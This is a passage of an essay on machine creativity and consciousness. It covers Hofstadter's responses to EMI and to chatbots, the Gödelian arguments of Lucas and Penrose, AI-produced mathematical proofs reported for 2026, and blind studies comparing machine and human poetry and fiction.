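In the spring of 1995, Hofstadter came across an EMI mazurka in a book by Cope. He had loved Chopin all his life and knew the fifty or sixty real mazurkas very well, so he felt sure nobody could fool him. He played the piece several times with growing confusion. In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, he says that he might not have accepted it as a lost work by Chopin, but would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it. It seemed to him nostalgic, a little Polish, and not emotionally empty.

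Hofstadter had allowed for forgeries in his forecast, and this piece was certainly an imitation. But he had expected forgeries to be shallow, and this one moved him. He admitted that he would have paid EMI little attention if he had read only a description of how it worked.

Over the following months he lectured on EMI around the United States and Canada, and informally tested his audiences. He would play a handful of short two-voice pieces, tell them that at least one was by Bach and at least one by EMI, and ask them to vote on which was which. Usually about two-thirds picked the real Bach, and those who got it wrong included some of the more sophisticated listeners.

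Hofstadter also played one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, nearly all the composition and theory faculty thought EMI's mazurka was the Chopin, though Hofstadter gives no count. Kala Pierson, a student in the audience, wrote to him that the audience gasped when he announced the answer. At the University of Oregon in 1997, listeners heard one piece by Bach, one by EMI and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. They thought EMI's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by EMI.

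The Eastman vote is weak evidence about EMI in general, though it sounds like the most impressive of these results. Nearly all the faculty were wrong, so they were clearly not guessing but had heard a difference and misjudged it. Everyone also judged the same two mazurkas, and EMI's may have been an unusually good imitation and Chopin's an unusually odd original. The Bach result is more useful because Hofstadter got it repeatedly. It suggests that audiences could often tell the difference, but not reliably.

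Cope played a similar guessing game with his own audiences. Hutson reports that most non-musicians were right about half the time and most musicians only slightly more often, but adds that nobody had done a formal study. Hutson tried some of the pieces on two composers at MIT. Peter Child mistook one EMI piece for a human's. After Hutson told him that an EMI imitation of Bach was a fake, Child praised its part writing and then asked to see the answer key. John Harbison, a Pulitzer Prize winner, could not decide between a real Bach and an imitation, but had no trouble with Chopin. He said one of the fakes had fragments that sounded very authentic but "didn't string together very well", which fairly describes how a program like EMI would go wrong.

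Hofstadter had claimed that a program without emotions would write nothing beautiful, so even a few good pieces by EMI are strong evidence against his claim. These results would not support the further claim that EMI composed as well as Chopin.

### Hofstadter's three explanations

Hofstadter didn't consider the possibility that EMI had feelings, because by his account it had never heard a note or lived a moment of life. This put his forecast in doubt. In his lectures, and again in "Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye", his essay in Cope's book *Virtual Music* (2001), he offered three reasons for pessimism: Chopin, music or the human soul might be a lot shallower than he had thought.

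Hofstadter's worry about Chopin was personal, because he had always taken certain pieces as messages from one soul to another. If EMI could turn out piece after piece that affected him in the same way, he could no longer trust that such music "could only have come from a deep human source", and Chopin might have been just a very fluent craftsman. If all music was like this, he would lose that trust in every other great composer too. The third and worst possibility was that a few chips could match the most powerful works of art without any of the brain's complexity, and without any knowledge of love, struggle or death.

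In the terms used here, Hofstadter's sign claim failed along with his production claim, so he could no longer treat beautiful music as proof that its composer had feelings. But it doesn't follow that Chopin felt less. Hofstadter had said that Kasparov could be a deep thinker even though Deep Blue played without deep thought. Chopin could likewise have composed from feeling even if a program could reach a similar result by another route. Hofstadter would need other evidence of that feeling, such as Chopin's letters.

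Cope was much less troubled. In UC Santa Cruz's *Can Computers Compose?* (1996), which announced a debate between the two men, he said that composers rarely invent new sounds and mostly recombine ones they have heard. He warned against defining creativity so narrowly that no program could qualify. Hofstadter answered that EMI lacked a "motivating core", the desires and emotions that people get from a lifetime in the world. EMI plainly lacked one, but this could no longer explain why its music would be bad. Cope told Hutson that a German musicologist had reacted more strongly, pushing him at a conference and saying that music was dead and Cope had killed it.

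Hofstadter was still partly undecided when he wrote *Sounds Like Bach*, about 25 years after the forecast. He wondered whether style had a deep center that EMI still missed, and whether anyone would care about it once machines were producing large amounts of music that everybody applauded. He wrote that the day when music was finally reduced to patterns of syntax would be "a very dark day indeed".

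### From "hollow" to collapsing beliefs

By 2022 language models were writing fluent prose, but Hofstadter was not persuaded that they were conscious. *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* describes questions that he and his colleague David Bender put to GPT-3, an OpenAI model. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, the answer was 18 hours and 33 minutes. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, the answer was toast and fruit. Another answer was that the Andromeda galaxy would break into infinitely many parts if someone dropped a grain of salt on it.

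Hofstadter found a "mind-boggling hollowness" in GPT-3's answers. He called the model "cluelessly clueless" because it didn't know that it had no idea what it was talking about. He thought consciousness would require a system to know itself as well as people know themselves, and that this was decades away or more. But he asked readers not to hold him to this, since his record of predictions wasn't very impressive.

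The nine exchanges he printed were also selected, this time to make the machine look bad. They prove that GPT-3 could fail to notice nonsense, but not that it was unable to notice it. Users had found in 2020 that GPT-3 would reject many nonsense questions if the prompt told it that it was allowed to. Current chatbots usually point out, without being given such an instruction, that nobody can walk across the Channel and that eggs don't eat.

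A year later, in the interview with Kim, Hofstadter said it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had expected it to take hundreds of years before programs came close to the human mind. But they beat Kasparov, then the best Go players, and then began to translate, answer difficult questions and write poetry. It surprised him that anything deep could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. He now suspected that the human mind was less complex than he had believed when he wrote his books.

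He had also changed his mind about whether there was anything behind the words. His own program in the 1960s had thrown words together at random, but he thought that when a system uses words in a way that consistently tracks things in the world, people have to start granting that the words mean something. If there is meaning there are ideas, if there are ideas there is thinking, and if there is thinking "there is some degree of consciousness here". He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it we were. He still saw plenty of mistakes, such as a chatbot's supposed proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd. (It fails for n = 1, which gives 4.)

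Hofstadter responded to chatbots in nearly the opposite way to EMI. He was sure that EMI had no feelings, so its music made him doubt that beautiful music needs feeling. With chatbots, he continued to link thought with consciousness and concluded that they might be a little conscious. Both responses are logically open to anyone who makes a production claim and then sees a machine succeed. But the second does not make his forecast about music correct, because the forecast required emotions as complex as ours. Some degree of consciousness is much less than that, and consciousness in chatbots built decades after EMI could not explain EMI's music.

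Days after the interview came out, Hofstadter published an essay in *The Atlantic* that was much harsher about chatbots. According to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023), GPT-4 had produced an explanation, in his voice, of why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and he called the result "a travesty from top to bottom". He thought it was a deep mistake to trust systems that had never experienced the world outside text. This is compatible with the interview, because a system could think to some degree and still be a bad authority and a bad ghostwriter. But it suggests that he had not settled on one view of how lack of experience affects a machine's writing.

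In June 2025, Hofstadter was asked whether ChatGPT still scared the daylights out of him, and he said that all of today's AI did (Horgan 2025, *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*). He mentioned his essay from about 1993, "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether humanity's artificial successors would count as "us". He had later changed the year in the title to 2093, and he now wondered about 2033.

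### Whether EMI borrowed its feeling

The best defense of the 1979 forecast is that EMI had no feelings of its own, and its music depended on Chopin's. If Chopin wrote every fragment out of feeling, then a mazurka EMI assembled from those fragments hardly shows that such music can be written without feeling. Hofstadter took this argument seriously, writing in the abstract of a talk that musical meaning seems to come largely from the emotions of whoever first conceived the notes. In 1997 he told *The New York Times* that his only comfort was that EMI "doesn't generate style on its own", though this did not comfort him much.

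The defense preserves only a narrower claim, that someone must have felt something at some point in the history of a style. It gives up the claim that whoever composes a particular piece must feel something, which Hofstadter had applied in 1979 even to new pieces in the styles of Chopin and Bach. Testing the narrower claim would require building a program that learned from no human music and seeing whether people found its compositions beautiful.

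## Mathematical insight: Penrose's argument and the machine proofs of 2026

Anyone with enough patience can check line by line whether a mathematical proof is correct, whereas listeners could disagree about whether EMI's mazurkas were beautiful. People have also tried to use a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to prove that minds can do something no machine can. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas made this argument in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, also at Oxford, later tied it much more closely to consciousness.

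### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements. The rules are exact enough that a computer can check every derivation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to systems that can handle the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. If such a system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in it.

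Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that some statements about numbers were also statements about what the system could prove. He then built a formula, G, that amounts to "This formula has no proof in the system." If the system proved G, it could also confirm that the proof exists, which would show that G is false, and the system would contradict itself. So a consistent system never proves G. Since this is what G states, G is true.

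Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, argued from this that no machine is a complete model of the mind:

1. A machine works by a fixed set of rules, so the truths of arithmetic it can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a formula G that the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. Therefore the person can do something that the machine cannot.

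An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine would have a new Gödel formula, which Lucas could point to instead. Gonçalves quotes Polanyi's recollection that Turing, at the 1949 Manchester seminar, had already described a machine that would keep adding such formulas indefinitely. Lucas answered that this machine also follows a definite rule, so it has a Gödel formula too. Turing had objected in 1950 that nobody could triumph over all machines at once. Lucas said he didn't need to, because he was asking whether any single machine could be the same as a mind.

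Lucas thought people would one day build machines that outdid human minds "in nearly all respects", and he called the question they could not answer niggling and even trivial.

### Whether we can know that we are consistent

Most logicians reject the third step. A person who works through Gödel's proof learns that G is true if the system is consistent. An ordinary system of arithmetic can prove that conditional statement about itself, but by Gödel's second theorem it can't prove that it is consistent. So the person has an advantage over the machine only if she knows that its system is consistent. If the machine is supposed to be a model of her own mind, she has to know that her own reasoning is consistent.

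Lucas knew about this objection. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system can prove anything, but people don't assert just anything, and they drop contradictions when they find them. He thought their inconsistencies were like the occasional malfunctions of a machine. He also thought a mind could properly assert its own consistency on informal grounds, partly because thought would be impossible without that assumption.

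But we can need to assume something without knowing that it is true. Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, built a foundation for arithmetic on principles about sets that seemed obvious to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Lucas himself mentions the failure of naive set theory, and says that we would recast the system if the same thing happened to arithmetic. That is sensible, but a machine could do it too.

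Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his own theorem than Penrose did. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that the mind can never solve. He hoped the first was true, but did not think the theorem established it.

Near the end of his paper, Lucas brought in consciousness, arguing that because G refers to the system it belongs to, asking a machine about G is like asking it to be self-conscious. He held that a conscious being can reflect on its own performance without becoming anything else, while a machine can do this only if someone adds a part, which makes it a different machine. He added that if a very complicated device did get the Gödel question right, it would no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act", and its builders would have created a mind. This makes his claim very hard to refute,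 because a device that passed the test would not count as a counterexample.

### Penrose's version

Penrose presented his argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and tightened it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The later version uses computations that never stop. For example, a computer programmed to search for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will search forever, and we can see this without running the program.

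The computations that take one whole number as input can be numbered, with C_q(n) standing for the q-th computation applied to n. Suppose that a program A contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops, and that, given q and n, A halts only if C_q(n) runs forever. If A is always given the same number twice, as A(n, n), it is a computation with one input, so it is on the list at some number k. Then A(k, k) is the same computation as C_k(k). If A(k, k) halted, C_k(k) would have to run forever, which is a contradiction. We have therefore shown that C_k(k) runs forever, but A can't establish this because A(k, k) never halts.

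This reasoning depends on A being sound, meaning that it never wrongly reports that a computation runs forever. Penrose therefore concluded that mathematicians do not rely on any algorithm that they could know to be sound. They might still rely on one that is sound without their knowing it, or on one that is slightly unsound. Penrose found both possibilities implausible but did not disprove them. David Chalmers argued in 1995 that the argument's flaw was its assumption that we know we are sound, which leads to a contradiction whether or not we are machines.

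Here too, the link to consciousness is a separate step in the argument. Penrose thought that seeing a mathematical truth takes understanding, and that understanding takes awareness. He reasoned that if no algorithm has this understanding, awareness must depend on something in the brain that no computer can simulate, and he looked for it in an undiscovered part of quantum physics. He still held this view in 2024, when he recorded *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, a conversation about why he believes consciousness goes beyond computable physics. FQxI, a physics foundation, posted it in November 2026, but the recording predates the machine proofs.

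Unlike Searle, Penrose expected a machine's lack of awareness to show if someone questioned it for long enough, so his is a production claim. In the 1989 book, he suggested that ideas may well come up unconsciously, but that consciousness is needed to judge which are any good.

### What machines proved in 2026

In 1949, Newman asked whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper. He remarked that a machine could generate Gödel formulas, because doing so follows a definite rule, but that the paper itself seemed to need "an original set of syntheses".

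For decades machines did nothing like this. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof from an AI model and describes it as innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

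The Unique Games Conjecture followed on 6 October. It can be pictured as a problem about coloring maps on which every border has a rule, so that the color of one country settles the color of its neighbor. If some coloring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by picking a color for one country, following the rules outwards, and trying another color if that fails. But Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, with enough colors, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as a huge family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method) to tell maps where 99% of the rules can hold from maps where hardly 1% can. Computer scientists cared because the conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating a standard method of approximation is NP-hard (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

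OpenAI's proof comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. This check was useful because OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts that day, and the next day had to withdraw three and repair 14 over sign errors.

Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She told him that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a redundant way of writing out a solution, so that a few random checks will expose a bad one. She called this one "some alien craziness", different from the long code and the short code that researchers had been using. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI's help to read it.

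On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other. The determinant of a square table of numbers adds and subtracts products that take one entry from each row and column, and the permanent adds them all. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant of an n × n table grows only like a power of n. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent can't be computed with so few operations. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent takes at least about e^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c, and that OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any fixed power n^k is e^(k log n), so both bounds eventually exceed it.

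Both proofs end with a diagonalization, the kind of self-applying trick that Gödel used to build G and Penrose used on A. Zhang (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques. A few days earlier, Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that this proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean.

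In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere also matches the ordinary sphere smoothly. Two spaces have the same topology if their points can be matched continuously in both directions. For a smooth match, both directions must also be smooth. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) gives the example of y = x³, which is smooth, while its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero. The model constructed an "exotic" sphere that has no smooth match with the ordinary one, and Lean accepted the proof.

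OpenAI gave a second proof by another route. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted that the proof follows a program Morrison had helped develop and uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison had defined with two colleagues. So some of the ideas in the proof came directly from earlier work by people, as they usually do in human mathematics.

### What the proofs do to the two arguments

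The machine proofs of 2026 don't affect Lucas's formal argument. Every theorem that Lean accepts is a theorem of a formal system, and Lucas never doubted that machines could produce those. His argument concerns the one formula that the system can't prove, however many other theorems machines prove in it. The same is true of the formal part of Penrose's argument.

The formal argument also gave no reason to think that machines would fail to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. A program that printed every possible Lean proof in order of length would eventually reach a proof of it, but this would take far longer than the age of the universe, because the number of candidates multiplies with every added line. The hard part is finding a promising idea among the useless ones, and Penrose thought this required conscious judgment. Lean can reject a bad proof once somebody has written it, but it can't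 suggest an idea such as a strange new code.

The 2026 proofs refute the informal forecast that original mathematics takes conscious insight, on the usual assumption that the models have no felt experience. Someone who drops that assumption could keep the forecast and conclude that the models are conscious. Penrose can't, because he holds that no computation is conscious. He could say that these problems turned out not to need understanding, as Hofstadter said about chess, but then it is hard to name any mathematics that requires it.

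He could also say that the insight belonged to the people whose papers the models learned from. This is plausible for the lasagna modules but much less so for Moshkovitz's bizarre code, since she knew what people had tried. These proofs are still not quite Newman's test. A present-day model can explain Gödel's paper because it has read about it, so a fair trial would need a model trained only on text written before 1931. Peirce's old complaint that a machine "cannot find its own problems" also still applies, because people posed all the problems in these examples.

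Language models also don't fit Lucas's picture of a machine well. Their outputs contradict one another, so they don't form a consistent system, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them. The models are closer to Putnam's inconsistent machine, which often corrects its mistakes when someone points them out. If you ask a chatbot about the Gödel formula for Lean's own system, it will answer that the formula is true if the system is consistent, and a person can't justify much more than that.

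### Solving problems and understanding them

The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. Mathematicians had anticipated this. In June the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, called for action on the challenges AI poses for mathematics research. On 11 September, a week after AI had solved another of the field's biggest open problems, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that language models can now solve major open problems, but said that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. They feared that mass-produced answers would crowd out the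 slow work of talks, discussions and simplification that turns a solution into something a student can learn.

The declaration makes no claim about consciousness. It doesn't say that machines lack insight, and it even refers to "AI-conceived ideas". But it does say that solving a famous problem "has been a certain sign of new insights", and it expresses concern that people can no longer rely on that sign. This resembles a sign claim, with insight in place of feeling.

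The medalists' standard dates from decades before machines met the old one, which answers critics who might suspect that it was invented in response. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) traces it to a 1994 essay by William Thurston, who won the medal in 1982. Thurston thought the real question was how mathematicians advance human understanding. In the essay, he also discussed the 1976 computer proof of the four-color theorem. He thought that most people who disliked the proof didn't doubt the theorem but wanted a proof they could understand.

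Still, mathematicians have not always acted as if they believed this. They built careers on solving famous problems first, and Collas argues that the field's economic incentives rewarded results as if they were the real work long before anyone trained a model. So the standard is old, but mathematicians now rely on it much more heavily. Whether this revision is fair depends on tests that apply well beyond mathematics.

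Peter Scholze, one of the 25, had put the point more narrowly in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, saying that the goal of research is *human* understanding. On this view of what mathematics is for, no machine could reach the goal alone, however much it understood and even if it turned out to be conscious.

Other mathematicians disagreed with the declaration. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but said that what counts as understanding keeps changing. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. András Juhász of Oxford wrote in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians should protect people's ability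 to understand mathematics, but not keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working.

### Who gets the credit

The medalists also complained that companies rushed to announce solutions without properly citing earlier work. Dor Minzer of MIT had spent seven years on questions close to the Unique Games Conjecture, and he and two doctoral students had recently proved a weaker, related statement. On the day of the declaration, he heard a rumor that OpenAI had proved the full conjecture. Three days later, Minzer's team posted a 95-page paper with a note that the mathematics was complete but the paper was not yet in the state they wanted, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026). OpenAI's later result was stronger than theirs.

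Nobody has settled whose name belongs on a machine's proof. The six Poincaré papers list "OpenAI" as the author (Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof*, 2026). Anthropic gave its model more of the credit. According to Zhang, the company said that Claude found the VP ≠ VNP proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song took a third course when they posted a fast new method in November for finding the network with the smallest total weight that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. They put their names on the paper but wrote in it that an OpenAI model had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the argument and then made it simpler and clearer, which is the work the medalists were afraid nobody would do.

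## Blind comparisons of machine and human poetry and fiction

No program can certify that a sonnet is good the way the proof checker Lean can verify a machine's proof, so most of the evidence comes from blind comparisons. Some readers prefer ChatGPT's poems to T. S. Eliot's, while others reject nearly every machine text they see. Much of the disagreement depends on who the readers were, which model wrote the texts and how much help it had.

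### Ten famous poets against ChatGPT

Most of the later work responds to Porter and Machery's (2024) *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They chose ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and took five of the less popular short poems by each. For each poet, they also asked ChatGPT 3.5 to write a short poem in that poet's style and kept the first five results, regardless of quality.

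Each of 1,634 people saw ten poems, five by one poet and five AI imitations of that poet, and said whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of the 16,340 judgments, 46.6% were correct, slightly fewer than the 50% expected from guessing. With so many judgments, the shortfall isn't luck. The readers had noticed a difference between the poems and misread it. The five poems they least often called human were all by human poets.

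In a second experiment, 696 other people rated ten of the poems, five by machine and five by humans, on 14 qualities such as beauty, rhythm and wit. On a seven-point scale of overall quality, the machine poems scored about one point higher on average, and every machine poem scored higher than every human one. Originality was the only quality on which the machine poems did not score clearly higher.

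Porter and Machery think people liked the machine poems because they were easier to understand. For example, Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" makes fun of a newspaper that no longer exists and compares its readers to a field of corn, while ChatGPT's imitation of Sylvia Plath is plainly about sadness. When people in the first experiment explained their guesses, they said 144 times that a human poem didn't make sense, but only 29 times that a machine poem didn't. They apparently expected to prefer human poetry, so when they liked a poem, they assumed a human wrote it. Once the researchers allowed for how highly people had rated the poems, the tendency to mistake machine poems for human ones disappeared.

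The second experiment also tested whether beliefs about who wrote the poems affected readers' ratings. The researchers told one group that professional poets had written all ten poems, told another that AI had, and told a third nothing about authorship. Although readers liked the machine's poems, those who believed that AI had written all ten rated their overall quality about 0.8 points lower than those who believed that poets had.

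Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, looked for the same effect in fiction and found little. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words. Each of 254 Americans read one of them, credited to Claude, to a writer called J. Taylor, or to no one. The average rating out of 7 was 4.5 for Claude, 4.7 for J. Taylor and 4.4 with no author named, and in a sample of this size those differences could be due to chance. But readers typically guessed that J. Taylor had spent about two and a half hours on the story and Claude six minutes.

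The two results may differ because Porter and Machery compared AI with professional poets, whereas nobody had heard of J. Taylor. Either way, these ratings show how people judge a text when they think they know where it came from, not what a machine can write.

### Banal poems and inexperienced readers

In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) urged anyone impressed by the study to read the poems. With one arguable exception, Davis found no original or interesting thought, metaphor or phrase in ChatGPT's fifty poems. In one imitation of Allen Ginsberg, art is a beacon of hope "That helps us to cope and to cope." All five imitations of Whitman rhyme, though Whitman is famous for unrhymed verse. Some of the better lines were copied from the poets. One "imitation" of Chaucer is the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and one of Emily Dickinson begins with a whole stanza of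 hers.

ChatGPT's technique was also narrow. Of its 49 poems, excluding the copied Chaucer, 42 use four-line stanzas, and nearly all follow the simplest rhyme schemes. Davis proposed a rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. The rule sorts about 88% of the hundred poems correctly. Davis thought readers would also have scored very high if they had first seen five labeled examples of each kind.

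"Indistinguishable" is therefore too strong a word for these poems. Readers without practice failed to tell them apart, but the texts contained plenty of clues. The rule, though, detects one model's habits in response to one short instruction, and Davis found it after seeing the poems. It would wrongly attribute to ChatGPT about one in seven poems in an anthology of 702 human poems. It is useless for sonnets, because it attributes all five of Shakespeare's to ChatGPT.

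The readers were also inexperienced. About 90% read poetry a few times a year or less, and two-thirds were not at all familiar with the poet they were judging. Porter and Machery found that more experienced readers did no better, but their sample included few such readers.

People were bad at judging unsigned poems long before machines wrote any. In 1929 the critic I. A. Richards published students' comments on thirteen poems he had given them without the poets' names. Davis quotes George Orwell's account, in which the students praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes and showed little enthusiasm for a sonnet by John Donne. Davis grants that it can be reasonable to prefer cheerful, shallow verse. But if inexperienced readers also undervalue Donne, their preference for ChatGPT's poems is weak evidence that those poems were good.

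### Other languages and newer models

ChatGPT 3.5 was already old when the study came out, and English dominates the text that models learn from. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues therefore tested a newer model, GPT-4.5, in Czech in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025). They cut published poems at a natural break, had the model write another stanza, and used whatever it produced unedited. The 126 participants, who were mostly young and few of whom read poetry often, each judged 16 stanzas, some by the model and some by the poets.

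Readers correctly identified whether a human or a machine had written the verse 45.8% of the time. Their accuracy was 40.2% on modern verse and 51.4% on nonsense verse, which is about chance. The gap supports the idea that readers take clarity as a sign of human authorship, because they thought the machine's modern stanzas made much more sense than the human ones, while in the nonsense verse there was little difference. One of the human nonsense poems, by T. R. Field, consists almost entirely of invented words that sound Slavic, and GPT-4.5 continued it with a mixture of invented words and real Slovak.

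Readers rated stanzas much higher when they believed a human had written them, although on average they liked the machine's stanzas more. Marklová and colleagues point out that people might dislike a stanza because they suspect a machine wrote it, or suspect a machine because they dislike the stanza. Only an experiment that assigns the authorship labels, as Porter and Machery's did, can separate these two explanations.

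Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, compared six models on Japanese haiku, which traditionally have 17 sound units and mention a season. The human haiku had all won prizes. Each of 144 students at Japanese universities judged six of these mixed with six by one of the models. One of GPT-5's haiku reads, in translation, "Frost columns, / in the footprints of zori, / morning light." (Zori are sandals.)

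Students were right 49.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 50.3% against Google's Gemini 2.5, but 67% against a Japanese version of LLaMA-2, a much smaller and older model. So they could often tell prize-winning haiku from a weak model's, but not from a better model's. However, the researchers discarded machine haiku that broke the rules of the form, and a poem this short gives a model few chances to make mistakes.

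In a smaller study, *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 readers who knew English poetry were right in 44.7% of 320 judgments. The readers would have scored 75% by answering "AI" every time, because three-quarters of the poems came from machines.

### Readers who study literature

Tohar and colleagues asked 50 humanities students and graduates to tell human from machine-written Hebrew poems, and the readers did no better than chance. But the researchers had first spent seven months training GPT-4 in something like a poetry workshop. In each session they introduced a principle, asked for drafts, criticized them and asked for revisions. GPT-4 then summarized the lesson, and the researchers gave it the summary in later sessions. They never changed the model itself. GPT-4 chose the pen name Naomi Efron, and a commercial publisher later released a book of its poems.

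The researchers generated 30 new poems for the test and chose 20, avoiding near-duplicates and aiming for a range of subjects. They then lost two to a recording problem. Choosing 20 poems out of 30 is much less selective than picking the four best haiku out of 2,000, so the result is fairly strong evidence about single poems. The near-duplicates also show that the model repeated itself, which a reader who sees only three of its poems would be unlikely to notice.

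In one of Efron's published poems, the speaker wonders whether its voice may say "me" and complains that "Nothing seemed mine when read inside lines I had not written." Tohar and colleagues think that such self-reference and the emotional scenes in other poems narrow the difference between people and machines. They do narrow the difference in what each can write, but the lines are weak evidence of a self because the model learned from human writing.

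In the workshop, GPT-4 wrote convincing free verse in Hebrew but never learned to keep up regular rhyme and meter, the two things most people associate with sonnets. Tohar and colleagues suspect that this is because a model predicts one word at a time, whereas rhyme needs planning. That can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT 3.5 also predicts one word at a time, and it rhymed almost constantly in English. Readers of the Czech nonsense verse thought GPT-4.5 rhymed as well as the human poets. A shortage of Hebrew verse in the training text seems a likelier cause.

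Korean literature students were harder to fool. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features*, Park, Yu and Kim (2026) started from a common complaint that models write prose and break it into lines. They measured how machine poems in Korean differed from human ones and turned the differences into five instructions for the model: match the length of a given human poem, vary the length of its lines, vary how the lines end, use fewer connecting endings, and be less strict about spacing between words.

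Five students of Korean literature then ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally each poem read as human-written. Every set had a human poem, one that GPT-5.2 wrote without the instructions and one that it wrote with them. First place earned two points and second place one, so each student could give a kind of poem at most 80 points, and random ranking would give each kind about 40. The human poems averaged 48.8 points, the poems written with the instructions 45.0 and those written without them 26.2.

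A recent model's poems did badly with knowledgeable readers until the model received advice about form, and then they nearly caught up with the human poems. The remaining gap could be due to chance, but a test with five readers who often disagreed can't rule out a real difference. The advice was about line lengths and spaces. It is hard to see how such advice could have added feeling to a poem that lacked it, so what the students disliked in the unguided poems was at least partly technique.

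### Prose in the style of famous authors

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the most demanding of these experiments, on literary prose. Their expert readers were 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts, the standard American degree in creative writing. They also wrote the human texts, but none judged their own. Each task was to write a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 admired authors, including Annie Ernaux, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) all received twenty samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an account of what should happen in the passage.

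When the models had only these instructions, experts strongly preferred the human writing, choosing the AI passage for quality about 27% of the time (odds ratio 0.13). They favored the human passages almost as strongly for matching the author's style. General readers, all college-educated, saw no difference in style and slightly preferred the AI's writing.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, separately on the work of each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's books, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. Then they trained the model to turn each description back into the original passage. They left the passage that the writers and models had to recreate out of the training text, and checked that the model's output did not copy it.

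Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference. They now chose the machine passages 58% of the time for quality and 74% for style, while general readers chose them 70% of the time for quality and 80% for style. An AI-text detector had caught 97% of the earlier machine passages but caught only 3% of the fine-tuned model's. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the many clichés in the earlier passages explained part of the experts' dislike, and that this effect almost disappeared after fine-tuning.

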